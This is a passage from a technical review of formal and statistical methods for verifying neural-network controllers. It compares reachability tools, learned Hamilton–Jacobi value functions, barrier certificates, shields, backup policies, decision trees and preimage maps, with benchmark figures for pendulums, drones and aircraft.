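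The cart-and-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a claim about ten seconds of behavior covers 500 decisions, and the enclosure can grow at each one. The specification also requires the pole to settle to within 0.001 of upright. CORA's proof covers a starting set 40% as wide as the original in each variable, or less than 3% of the original volume.

Many failures came from loose enclosures rather than a lack of time. CORA returned "unknown" after less than six seconds for the double pendulum and after 95 seconds for docking. In the docking task, its simulated trajectories appeared stable while the computed reachable set exploded. Extra time can help by letting the tool split the starting set further, but the number of pieces then grows exponentially.

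Disproving a false claim is much easier. An airplane controller and a second double-pendulum controller violate their specifications, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation in under seven seconds. CORA first simulates random runs. If one fails, it repeats that run with reachability analysis, because rounding errors in an ordinary simulation could produce a false failure.

Little changed between 2025 and 2026. The benchmarks were the same, NNV dropped out, and the remaining four tools reached essentially the same verdicts. The main improvement was in JuliaReach, whose developers had rewritten its Taylor-model libraries. Its time fell from 40 minutes to 14 for the double pendulum, and from 232 seconds to 66 for a spring-mounted cart. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report only one new proof among the returning tools the previous year. In 2025, CORA took 423 seconds for the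 ordinary navigation network and 2 seconds for the one trained on sets. For the quadrotor, CORA took 30 seconds and CROWN-Reach took 3,485.

For closed loops, Nasir and Zenati's criticism about computation still applies. Some proofs take less than a second, but every tool can fail on a task with only four variables. Each proof also covers only a small set of starting states. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the starting angle spans 0.175 radians and the velocity 0.2. Covering every angle, and velocities up to 8 in either direction, would take about 2,900 boxes of that size. At a few seconds per box, this is feasible in two dimensions, but each proof would cover only one second of motion.

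### A safety value for every state

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability covers the whole state space in one calculation. It begins with a margin g(s) that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at unsafe ones. For the simplified pendulum, g could be 0.2 − |θ|. The value V(s) is the smallest margin over the horizon, starting from s, when the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as harmful as possible. If V(s) is positive, some controller can keep the system safe over the horizon. Otherwise, the disturbances can force it into the unsafe set.

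A computer can find V by working backwards in time. With no steps left, V₀(s) = g(s). With one more step,

Vₖ₊₁(s) = min( g(s), max over actions a of min over disturbances d of Vₖ(s') )

where s' is the state that follows from s, a and d. In continuous time, this rule becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

Suppose that the pendulum leans 0.15 radians to the right and is moving right with velocity 0.4, with no disturbances. Its margin is 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05. After one step the lean is 0.19 whatever the push, because a push changes the velocity first and the angle only one step later. Even with the best available push, u = −1, the velocity rises to 0.45, so after two steps the lean is 0.235. The two-step value is 0.2 − 0.235 = −0.035. The pendulum's current lean counts as safe, but no controller can stop it from passing the 0.2 limit by the second step.

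This value describes the best possible controller, which may differ from the trained one. For example, the first section's full-strength policy lets the pole fall when it starts at rest at θ = 0.05, but that state has a positive value because another policy can recover from it. To verify a particular policy, engineers have to replace the maximum over actions with the action that the policy chooses. Many instead use the best-controller version as a safety filter, which lets the trained policy act until the value approaches zero and then switches to the best controller.

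The standard way to compute V is to store it on a grid, and the size of the grid limits the method. With 100 points per axis, the number of cells is 100^d:

| State variables | Cells | Memory at 4 bytes per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | 40 kilobytes |
| 4 | 10^8 | 400 megabytes |
| 6 | 10^12 | 4 terabytes |
| 8 | 10^16 | 40 petabytes |
| 12 | 10^24 | 4 million exabytes |

In two or three dimensions, the result is a map of every state from which the system can stay safe, computed without sampling. This weakens Nasir and Zenati's claim that existing methods give no clear picture of global behaviour, at least for small systems. The map is not quite a proof, because a grid only approximates V between its points. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* that it is hard to predict how fine the grid must be.

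### Replacing the grid with a network

In 2021, Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced DeepReach, which replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns a value for V. Training picks random states and times, measures how badly the network violates the Hamilton–Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the violation. Training starts at the end of the horizon, where V equals the known margin g, and gradually extends to earlier times, so nobody has to supply correct values in advance. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), memory and training time depend mainly on how complicated V is, and much less on the number of state variables.

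The trained network never satisfies the equation exactly. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that DeepReach penalises errors in both directions equally, even though their effects on safety differ. A value that is too low only makes the system more cautious, but one that is too high can label an unsafe state safe. They tested DeepReach on a six-variable problem with a known solution, in which one aircraft pursues another. The learned value was too high at about half of all states, and the network labelled 1.2% of the unsafe states safe.

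ConDR, the paper's own method, aims for a value slightly below the true one and penalises overestimates, which are the dangerous errors, more heavily than underestimates. This reduced the share of unsafe states labelled safe to 0.06%, while the share of safe states labelled unsafe rose from 0.32% to 0.65%.

Engineers can correct for the remaining errors if they know how large the errors are. ConDR builds its network so that the learned value never exceeds the margin g. If the network violates the rest of the equation by at most δ in the dangerous direction at every state and time, then over a horizon T its value is at most δT too high. Treating every state with a learned value of δT or less as unsafe would then catch all the unsafe states.

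The difficulty is finding a δ that holds everywhere. Givens and colleagues estimated it by sorting the violations at 200,000 random points and taking the 198,137th smallest. By the conformal bound described earlier, this value covers at least 99% of the sampled domain with 99.9% confidence. Albert Lin and Bansal had applied the same kind of check to simulated runs of a learned controller in 2024. Although the method starts from a worst-case definition of safety, its guarantee is statistical, and Givens and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a formal certificate. The remaining 1% may contain larger violations, which could lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

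Givens and colleagues tested the resulting safety filters on the six-variable pursuit problem, using starts from which the exact solution shows that escape is possible. Against a pursuer trained to cause collisions, an aircraft crashed in 16.0% of runs without a filter, 9.8% with the DeepReach filter and 7.8% with ConDR. For a quadrotor with 13 state variables and no pursuer, the collision rate was 8.5% without a filter, 8.1% with DeepReach and 5.2% with ConDR. No exact solution exists for the quadrotor, so a collision may have been unavoidable from some of those starts.

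Later methods add other training signals. MPC-DeepReach (2025) also simulates many possible control sequences from sampled states and trains the network on the results. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares MPC-DeepReach with the original DeepReach, Steer2Reach (another 2026 method), and its own method, also called Contract2Reach. Contract2Reach divides the horizon into time slices and trains a separate network for each, working backwards. It labels a state safe only if two different estimates agree.

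Lee and colleagues drew a million random starting states for each system and ran the controller that each network implies. The false-safe rate is the share of states labelled safe from which that controller failed. They also examined 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space of a 40-variable system and counted those in which the predicted boundary had the wrong number of curves. The figures below use the learning rate that gave each method its best overall match.

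| Method | False-safe rate, 13-variable quadrotor | False-safe rate, 40-variable system | Slices with the wrong number of boundary curves, 40-variable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 3.71% | 6.60% | 58% |
| MPC-DeepReach | 0.14% | 0.25% | 72% |
| Steer2Reach | 0.20% | 2.53% | 62% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.24% | 3.04% | 27% |

These methods can handle problems far too large for a grid, which at 100 points per axis would need 10^80 cells for the 40-variable system. On the quadrotor, only one in 700 of the states that MPC-DeepReach labels safe is actually unsafe. On the 40-variable system, it has the lowest false-safe rate but is the least accurate about the shape of the boundary. On some slices it labels every state the same, although the true boundary runs through them. These slices occupy a negligible share of the 40-dimensional space, so random starts almost never land near them. An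 agent whose task keeps it near one of them would encounter the error at a rate far above the false-safe rate.

The methods' results also depend on training settings. When Lee and colleagues varied the learning rate on the 40-variable system, the overlap between DeepReach's safe set and the true one averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 48 percentage points, as some networks were nearly right and others almost useless. On a simpler model of a drone moving vertically, DeepReach labelled almost all of the state space safe, and at least 81% of those labels were wrong.

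Solanki and colleagues replaced the statistical check with a proof. Their method, CARe, translates the trained network and the Hamilton–Jacobi equation into a logical formula. A solver then searches the whole domain for a state and time where the network violates the equation by more than a chosen limit. If it finds one, training continues with extra samples near that point. If it proves that none exists, the learned value is certain to lie within a known distance of the true value. Engineers can then compute one set that contains the true reachable set and another that lies inside it.

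This gives a deterministic guarantee, but the search takes a lot of computation, and the problem is undecidable for general nonlinear formulas. Solanki and colleagues work through the example of a point that moves along a line under a controlled force. It has only two state variables, so a grid of 10,000 cells could also handle it.

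## Can certificates or simpler policies make proof affordable?

Reachability analysis follows the closed loop step by step, so errors and computing time build up as the horizon grows. A certificate avoids this buildup by using a function of the state that meets a few conditions, each involving at most one step, that together imply safety at every later step.

### One-step conditions and induction

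A barrier function B assigns a number to each state. It proves a closed loop safe if it meets three conditions:

1. B(s) ≥ 0 for every starting state s.
2. B(s) < 0 for every unsafe state s.
3. If B(s) ≥ 0, then B(s') ≥ 0 for every state s' that can follow s.

The proof is by induction. B is nonnegative at the start, and if it is nonnegative at one step, the third condition keeps it nonnegative at the next. Since B is negative in every unsafe state, the system never reaches one.

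Take the system s' = 0.8s + w, where the disturbance w can be anything between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step. Suppose that it starts with |s| ≤ 1 and that all states beyond 1 are unsafe. Then B(s) = 1 − |s| is a barrier function, because |s| ≤ 1 implies

|s'| ≤ 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.9

The bound holds forever, even if an opponent picks the disturbances. No number of safe test runs could establish that.

A badly chosen function can fail even when the system is safe. If the starting states satisfy |s| ≤ 0.3, then B(s) = 0.3 − |s| meets the first two conditions but not the third, because s = 0.3 can lead to s = 0.34. Replacing the 0.3 in B with any number from 0.5 to 1 would work.

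For the simplified pendulum, "the pole leans less than 0.2" doesn't work as a barrier, because whether the pole stays within that limit also depends on its velocity. Under the policy u = −20θ − 6ω, a suitable choice is

V(θ, ω) = θ² + 0.6θω + 0.1ω²

Substituting the update rules shows that V halves at every step, so a pole that starts in the region where V ≤ 0.0025 stays there. In this region the pole leans at most 0.16 and the policy never pushes harder than 1, so B = 0.0025 − V is a barrier function. The region includes the start at rest at θ = 0.05 and every start within 0.01 of zero. This proof holds for any number of steps, whereas reachability analysis with boxes could no longer prove safety for the starts within 0.01 of zero after 24 steps.

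V is also a Lyapunov function, because it is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Such a function proves that the system is stable, meaning it settles at the resting state. A system can have either stability or safety without the other. The system s' = 0.8s + w is safe but never settles if the disturbances continue. Without disturbances it settles at zero, but if the states between 0.4 and 0.6 were unsafe, a run starting at 1 would enter them at the third step, at 0.512.

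In continuous time, a trajectory has to cross the boundary B = 0 to leave the region, so a verifier only needs to show that no state on the boundary moves outwards. In discrete time, a state can jump over the boundary, so the verifier has to check the whole region.

### Learning a certificate

For complicated systems, researchers often train a neural network to serve as the certificate. Training lowers the number and size of violations of the certificate's conditions at sampled states, but as *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) points out, the resulting network carries no guarantee by itself. A common remedy is a loop with two programs. A learner proposes a certificate, and a verifier either proves that it meets the conditions everywhere or returns a state where it fails. The learner adds this counterexample to its training data and trains again.

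*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop to find Lyapunov functions built from ReLUs. Its verifier divides the state space into the regions where the network is linear. The function's lowest value in each region lies at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that the function is positive. The function's slope is also constant within a region, so the only difficulty in showing that the function falls comes from the system's dynamics, which the verifier handles by branch and bound. The verifier can process many regions in parallel and return many counterexamples at once, such as the 15 it found in one round for a pendulum with a neural policy.

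Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking such a certificate is co-NP-complete, so the worst case is still hard. A single violating state disproves a certificate, but no known algorithm can quickly confirm every valid one.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, check barrier functions by tracing the boundary from one linear region to the next. They found 7 of 24 trained certificates invalid.

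Other methods build the check into training. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) divide the state space into cells, bound the worst violation in each cell, and train the network to reduce the sum of these bounds. If the sum reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere. The method in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) also needs no separate verification once training succeeds.

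Kong and colleagues study systems with random disturbances, so they prove a lower bound on the probability that the system reaches its goal safely. Their certificate V is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and at least β in the unsafe set, and falls on average until the system reaches its goal. V can then reach β in at most a fraction 1/β of runs, since otherwise those runs alone would raise its average above 1. With β = 20, the probability of reaching the goal safely is at least 95%.

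The table shows some of the largest and hardest systems for which these methods produced proofs.

| System | State variables | What the certificate proves | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural policy | 2 | Stability | 11 s | Yarbrough and colleagues |
| Two-joint robot arm with a neural policy | 4 | Stability | 53 min | Yarbrough and colleagues |
| Epidemic in a network of ten nodes | 10 | Stability | 77 s | Yarbrough and colleagues |
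| Nonlinear benchmark called Decay | 6 | Safety | 5.5 h | Ren and colleagues |
| Tilt-rotor aircraft with a neural policy | 3 | Reaches its goal safely with 95% probability | 23 h | Kong and colleagues |
| Random growth process | 5 | Reaches its goal safely with 95% probability | 32 h | Kong and colleagues |

The times are not directly comparable. Ren and colleagues timed only the check of a finished certificate, while the other times include finding the certificate. Yarbrough and colleagues averaged only over successful runs. The ten-variable epidemic system has no policy, and the largest system with a neural policy has four variables.

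A slightly larger certificate can also take much longer to check. For the Decay system, Ren and colleagues checked two certificate networks that turned out to be invalid. The check took 33 minutes for the network with two layers of 10 units and almost nine hours for the one with two layers of 12.

Language models can propose certificates too. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a formula, and for a policy if the system needs one. They send each condition to an automatic solver or to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In one example, solvers settled three of the four conditions but ran out of time on the last, which involved a cosine. A language model then proved it in Lean on its third attempt. The method verified 81 of 105 systems, and the whole run took two and a half hours.

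Cao and colleagues also rechecked 19 certificates that earlier tools had accepted. Only 11 met the exact conditions, four failed, and four were inconclusive because the solver had tolerated small numerical errors. Many tools leave out a small area around the resting state, where a Lyapunov function is close to zero and hard to check. Yarbrough and colleagues, for example, leave out states within one millionth of the resting state.

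### Checking only sampled states

Dividing the state space into cells takes much more computation as the number of variables grows. For the random growth process, Kong and colleagues needed 11 minutes with three variables, 71 minutes with four and 32 hours with five. They therefore offer a weaker version that checks the conditions only at randomly sampled states and adjusts the last layer of the network until all of them pass. The number of samples needed under the scenario approach doesn't depend on the number of state variables. With a million samples, this version took 94 seconds on the ten-variable process.

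The result is a statistical guarantee about the certificate. If the samples are uniform, then with confidence 1 − 10^−9 the conditions hold everywhere except in a set covering at most 0.013% of the state space. The induction fails if a trajectory enters that set, so the 95% or 99% bound on the system's behaviour no longer follows.

In ten dimensions, 0.013% of a cube's volume is enough to fill a smaller cube 41% as wide in every direction. Trajectories may also visit the exceptional set more than 0.013% of the time. Suppose the system s' = 0.8s + w, with w uniformly random, fails whenever s lies between 0 and 0.00026. This interval is 0.013% of the range from −1 to 1, but the system spends most of its time near zero and lands in the interval about once in 1,000 steps. At ten steps a second, it would fail within a few minutes on average.

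### Shields

A certificate can also protect an unverified policy. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, study control barrier functions, which require only that some permitted action keeps the system in the safe region. That doesn't prove that a given policy will choose such an action, but a component called a shield can replace unsafe actions at run time.

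The pendulum's function V is enough to build a shield. Whenever the network proposes a push, the shield computes the next state. If V would stay at or below 0.0025, the shield allows the push. Otherwise it uses u = −20θ − 6ω. Suppose the pole is at rest at θ = 0.05 and the network proposes no push. V would rise to 0.00425, so the shield pushes with u = −1 and V falls to 0.00125. The replacement push is always available inside the region, so the pole never falls, whatever the network proposes. The proof doesn't involve the network's weights, so retraining the network doesn't invalidate it.

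The proof depends on the model that predicts the next state. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shield moves the verification problem to the shield itself, which must be provably safe and stay in place for as long as the agent operates. The learned safety filters in the previous section play the same role but lack such a proof.

A shield with a small safe region also interferes more than necessary. The pendulum's region allows a lean of at most 0.16, although leans up to 0.2 are safe. Finding a large region that is still provably safe is the hard part, and it gets harder with more state variables.

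### Training with a backup policy

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) start with a small base set around a resting state rather than computing the whole region. They prove that a simple linear controller keeps the system in the base set. They then train a backup policy to bring the system into that set quickly, without passing through unsafe states.

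A state is recoverable if the backup policy, starting from it, stays safe and reaches the base set within a fixed time. The recoverable states form an invariant set because, after one step under the backup policy, the rest of the trajectory still leads to the base set. A computer can check whether a state belongs to this set by simulating the backup policy, so the set doesn't need to be described with a formula. The backup policy doesn't need its own proof either, because a poor one makes fewer states recoverable but those states are still safe.

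In the second phase, Yun and colleagues train the main policy with an extra layer at its output. Before each action, the layer simulates the backup policy from the current state and calculates how a change in the action would affect that trajectory. This produces a list of linear inequalities, which define a set K(s) of permitted actions. If the network proposes the action π(s), the layer picks the nearest permitted one:

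the u in K(s) that minimises ‖u − π(s)‖²

From any recoverable state, the backup policy's own action satisfies the inequalities, so at least one action is always permitted. The layer is differentiable, so the network can learn to work within the limits.

Yun and colleagues tested the method on two tasks in which following the target path exactly would be unsafe. In the first, a vehicle with three state variables follows a path that swings 2.5 metres to each side of a lane, but must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. In the second, a drone with ten state variables flies a vertical loop that goes half a metre above a three-metre ceiling. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 episodes per trained policy.

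| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Adjustable penalty (SAC-Lag) | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Hand-built or computed barrier function (CBF-RL) | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Earlier shield with a backup policy (MPS) | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
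| New method, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| New method, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The learned backup policy reduced the errors because it made more states recoverable. Near the drone's ceiling, the share of task-relevant states that were recoverable rose from 35.5% to 69.3%. In the lane task, the learned policy followed the path about as closely as SAC-Lag, which left the safe set in most episodes.

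When Yun and colleagues removed the extra layer after training, no drone episode was safe. Every episode was safe when they added the layer only after training, but tracking was 41% to 45% worse. Training the drone's two policies took about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor, and each decision takes 0.62 milliseconds.

The proof requires the system to start in a recoverable state and to have known, deterministic dynamics in which the action enters linearly. Yun and colleagues suggest that a differentiable simulator could replace the explicit equations. The theorem also assumes the inequalities hold throughout the backup trajectory, but the software checks them only at a finite number of moments. Extending the guarantee to the time between checks requires further assumptions about how fast the system can change and how often the controller acts. The guarantee doesn't cover wind, errors in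 the model or mistakes in reading a camera image. Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

### Trees and programs

Another option is to replace the neural policy with something easier to analyse, such as a decision tree. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the angle is above 0.03, and assigns one action to each final branch, or leaf. A tree seven levels deep has at most 128 leaves. To check a single decision, a verifier only has to find which leaves overlap the given box of inputs. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree, whereas the same check is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

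In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which trains a neural network and then trains a decision tree to imitate it. They proved that a tree for balancing a pole on a cart stayed safe for ten steps. In 2019, He Zhu and colleagues used inductive synthesis, a search over short programs guided by counterexamples, to find both a program that approximates a neural policy and an invariant that proves the program safe. They then used the program as a shield for the network.

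In VESPA, König and colleagues verify decision trees with reachability analysis and use counterexamples to improve them. The verifier splits each box of states at the tree's tests, and these splits are exact because each test involves only one variable. It then computes which states each piece can reach under the single action the tree assigns to it. If a piece reaches the unsafe set, the program traces it back several steps and starts further training from the states it finds there.

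König and colleagues also retested VIPER on the cart and pole. None of 21 trees passed a 200-step verification, and they found actual failures in 20 of them. One tree with nearly the highest possible reward failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts. A tester would need about 25 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, and the ten-step proof would not have revealed it either.

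Before the extra training, VESPA could verify König and colleagues' own cart-and-pole trees for an average of 63.8 steps. Afterwards the average rose to at least 92.7, but no tree reached the target of 200, and 40 of the 48 runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. Average reward fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. The median was still 492, so a minority of trees account for most of the loss. König and colleagues suggest that the trees got worse because the extra training stopped each episode at step 200, while the reward counts 500 steps.

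The method worked better for a car that has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. The goal was to prove that the car reaches the top within 200 steps. None of the original trees got it there from every start. After at most five rounds of training, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree with a complete proof, compared with 46 when the extra training used ordinary starts. Average reward rose from 84 to 92.

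The gain in verification time is harder to judge because König and colleagues don't time their verifier against tools for neural networks on the same tasks. A typical check took 23 seconds for the car and three minutes for the cart and pole. Trees make each decision easy to check, but each question in the tree can split a set of states in two, so the number of pieces can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

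### Where the cost goes

One objection to all these methods is that they move the work instead of removing it. The conditions for a barrier function are simple, but somebody has to find the function, and a search may fail because the policy is unsafe or because it covered the wrong kind of function. Yarbrough and colleagues use a two-variable system that always settles at its resting state, although mathematicians have proved that no polynomial can serve as its Lyapunov function over the whole plane. Finding a ReLU network that proves stability on a limited square took 8 seconds. The exact conditions can also affect whether a search succeeds. In an example from *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025), the search failed under one set of conditions and succeeded under another with a network of the same size.

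The methods also limit which policies engineers can use. A decision tree that tests one variable at a time works better with four sensor readings than with a camera image. A backup policy helps only if the system can reach a safe state, such as hovering for a drone. An aircraft low on fuel may have no such state.

Defenders can reply that engineers routinely design systems so that others can check them. Coding rules for safety-critical software often ban recursion and require a fixed limit on every loop, although this excludes many correct programs. The search for a certificate also happens only once, and the finished proof covers an unlimited horizon. Others can check the proof without repeating the search or trusting the program that found it.

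This reply is more convincing when the restrictions reduce performance only a little, and the results vary widely. The drone with a learned backup policy followed its path more closely than any of the unsafe alternatives, while the provable lane-following controller of Wu and colleagues earned much less reward than the alternatives. For systems with a few state variables and well-known dynamics, the reply is convincing because a proof is worth a modest loss of reward.

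The case for certificates and simpler policies is weaker when engineers have to judge a policy they didn't design and can't retrain. They can search for a certificate, which may not exist in the form they try, or add a shield, which changes the system they set out to verify. Both options require a model of the environment accurate enough to predict the next step.

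## What does a map of behaviour show that a verdict does not?

When a proof fails, an engineer has to repair the policy, which is easier if they know where it goes wrong. For example, the robot from the first section must not drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. To keep the example small, we assume it has two inputs: the distance d to the obstacle in metres, and the direction g of the goal, from −1 (far left) through 0 (straight ahead) to 1 (far right). The rule applies when d is at most 0.5, so the box of inputs to check measures 0.5 by 2, an area of 1. The robot travels at 0.5 metres per second and chooses between forward, left and right ten times a second, so each step forward covers 5 centimetres.

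Two policies break the rule. Policy A drives forward when d ≥ 0.4 + |g|, which happens when the goal is almost straight ahead and the obstacle is 40 to 50 centimetres away. Policy B drives forward when the obstacle is at most 5 centimetres away and the goal is far to the left.

| What the engineer receives | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Violated | Violated |
| Counterexample | d = 0.47, g = 0.02 | d = 0.03, g = −0.9 |
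| Violation rate | 1% | 1% |
| Map | Triangle: d from 0.4 to 0.5, \|g\| at most d − 0.4 | Rectangle: d from 0 to 0.05, g from −1 to −0.8 |

An engineer learns from the verdict only that each policy breaks the rule somewhere. A counterexample gives one situation to replay and study. In *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, Marzari (2026) describes how a verifier found an input that sends a trained navigation robot into an endless loop of alternating moves. When the researchers added an obstacle, the robot's sensor readings changed, and it left the loop and reached its goal. But one input doesn't show how many others have the same effect, and collecting more helps only partly. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) found thousands of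 inputs for which their networks gave unsafe advice, but those inputs don't show how the networks behave between them.

A verifier can also search for the setting at which its verdict changes. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) calls this setting a breakpoint. For policy A, the rule holds if it applies only to obstacles closer than 40 centimetres, and repeatedly halving the search range would find that distance to within a centimetre in about six checks. For policy B, the rule fails no matter how short the distance is. Yang and colleagues use such gaps to set penalties during retraining, because learning from one counterexample per round is slow.

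### What a violation rate measures

The violation rate is the share of the input box in which the policy breaks the rule. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021) introduced it as a supplement to reward in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compared six aircraft collision-avoidance networks using two rules: never turn left when an intruder is close on the left, and never turn right when one is close on the right. All six networks earned the maximum reward, but their violation rates ranged from about 5% to 50%. On a set of dangerous situations, the estimated collision rate rose with the violation rate, from 0.72% to 14.21%.

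The real probability of failure can be higher than the violation rate, although Corsi and colleagues also call the rate an upper bound on that probability. The rate gives every part of the box equal weight, but an agent visits some parts more often than others. In 10,000 episodes of balancing a pole on a cart, Corsi and colleagues' agent rarely met the states in which it broke the rule. But a robot that steers towards its goal keeps g close to 0, so policy A would break the rule at almost every obstacle in its path despite a violation rate of 1%.

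The engineer can use the map and the robot's step length to work out how serious the errors are. Policy A drives on for a few steps, then turns while still at least 35 centimetres from the obstacle. Policy B hits the obstacle on the next step. The engineer might relax the rule for A, but would have to retrain B from starting states inside the rectangle or override its choice there.

Corsi and colleagues considered such an override for a robot arm. Before each move, a program would check whether the current input falls in any of a stored list of bad regions. At the arm's low violation rate, this check takes less time than a move, which lasts about 0.01 seconds. At a violation rate of about 12%, it would take 1.02 seconds, which is too slow. A map therefore needs to be compact even if only a program uses it.

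### Exact maps and their fragments

A program can draw an exact map by going through the on/off patterns of a ReLU network. Under each pattern, the condition "forward gets the highest score" becomes a list of linear inequalities. The inputs that satisfy them form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and the map is the union of these polytopes over all patterns. Computing the map is #P-hard, because anyone who has it can also measure the unsafe share.

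Suppose that policy A's network computes forward's lead over the better turn as

lead = d − 0.4 − ReLU(g) − ReLU(−g)

Both ReLUs switch at g = 0, so the exact method returns two triangles, one on each side of that line, although a single triangle would describe the same set. Every other unit that switches inside the triangle adds another line, and 20 lines can cut it into up to 211 pieces. Exact maps are hard to read because the network's arithmetic changes at most of the borders between these pieces but its decision stays the same. Marzari and colleagues add in their survey that the pieces often exhaust the computer's memory.

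### Maps from inside and outside

The tool PREMAP (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of the fragments by approximating the map. It can produce an inner map, which contains only inputs with the chosen output, or an outer map, which contains all such inputs and possibly others. An engineer would want an inner map of a policy's errors to retrain the policy on them, but needs an outer map to override every error.

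Both maps come from the linear bounds that verifiers use. Over the whole box, these bounds can place policy A's lead between d − 1.4 and d − 0.4. The lower bound is never positive, so the inner map is empty. The upper bound reaches zero at d = 0.4, so the outer map is the whole strip from d = 0.4 to d = 0.5, which is 20 times as large as the true triangle. If the program splits the box in half at g = 0, each ReLU is either on or off throughout each half. Both bounds then become exact, and both maps match the triangle.

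Larger networks need many splits. PREMAP chooses which piece to split next and adjusts the slopes of its bounds to make an inner map grow or an outer map shrink. It uses random samples to guide these choices, but an unlucky sample can't put a wrong input into an inner map. However, PREMAP can only estimate from samples how much of the true set the map covers.

Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with the verifier α,β-CROWN on a cart-and-pole policy. For one range of states, α,β-CROWN took 6.9 seconds to report that the property fails. PREMAP took 3.6 seconds to return two polytopes in which the property is certain to hold, covering 94.9% of the states where it holds. An engineer with only the first result might reject the policy over the whole range, although two simple polytopes contain most of the states where it behaves correctly.

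### Maps from samples

Sampling is faster still, but the resulting map may contain errors. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) introduced ε-ProVe, which draws n random inputs from a box and runs the network on each. It labels the box safe if all are safe, and unsafe if all are unsafe. Otherwise it halves the box and tests each half in the same way, repeating until the pieces reach a minimum size.

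The guarantee for a safe label rests on a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. If less than a fraction R of a box is safe, then n random inputs are all safe with probability below Rⁿ. This is the zero-failure bound again, applied to a box of inputs instead of a set of test runs. For m boxes to meet the standard together with confidence α, the method needs

(1 − Rⁿ)^m ≥ α

With R = 99.5% and α = 99.9%, a single box takes 1,379 samples, and 10,000 boxes take 3,216 samples each.

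The guarantee allows up to 0.5% of each box labelled safe to be unsafe. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues used 3,500 samples per box, so at least one would almost certainly fall in policy B's rectangle. If the rectangle were a tenth as large, every sample would miss it about 3% of the time. The method would then label the whole box safe, even though the robot crashes from every state in the rectangle.

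On a small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to find safe regions covering 78.5% of the box. An exact count took almost four hours and gave 79.1%. Another test used two navigation networks with 22 inputs and a rule against choosing an unsafe action near an obstacle. For one network, ε-ProVe labelled the whole box safe, and an exact verifier confirmed this. For the other, it found 545 safe regions covering 65% of the box, while a separate estimate from a million samples put the safe share at 68%. Each region has a lower and an upper limit for every input, so this map contains 23,980 numbers.

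Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, tried to reduce the number of regions. Their method, RF-ProVe, labels 20,000 random inputs and trains many shallow decision trees on them. Each leaf of a tree is a box, and the method keeps the leaves that contain only inputs with the chosen output. It then draws fresh samples from these boxes and discards any box where a sample has a different output. For a lunar-lander policy, this second test reduced the map from 190 boxes to 42 and its error from 3.54% to 0.3%.

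RF-ProVe's formal guarantee is weaker than its 99.9% confidence level suggests. That level applies to each box separately, so the guaranteed confidence that 136 boxes all meet the standard is only about 87%. RF-ProVe also accepts a box without drawing new samples if the box already contains enough training inputs, even though it chose the box because those inputs agreed. The measured errors were still below the 0.5% limit.

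### How the methods compare

In their survey, Marzari and colleagues compare these methods using figures from the paper that introduced RF-ProVe. The table adds the number of regions, also from the RF-ProVe paper. VCAS is a set of nine small networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, and its figures are averages over the nine. In Dubin's rejoin, one aircraft has to join another in formation.

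| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
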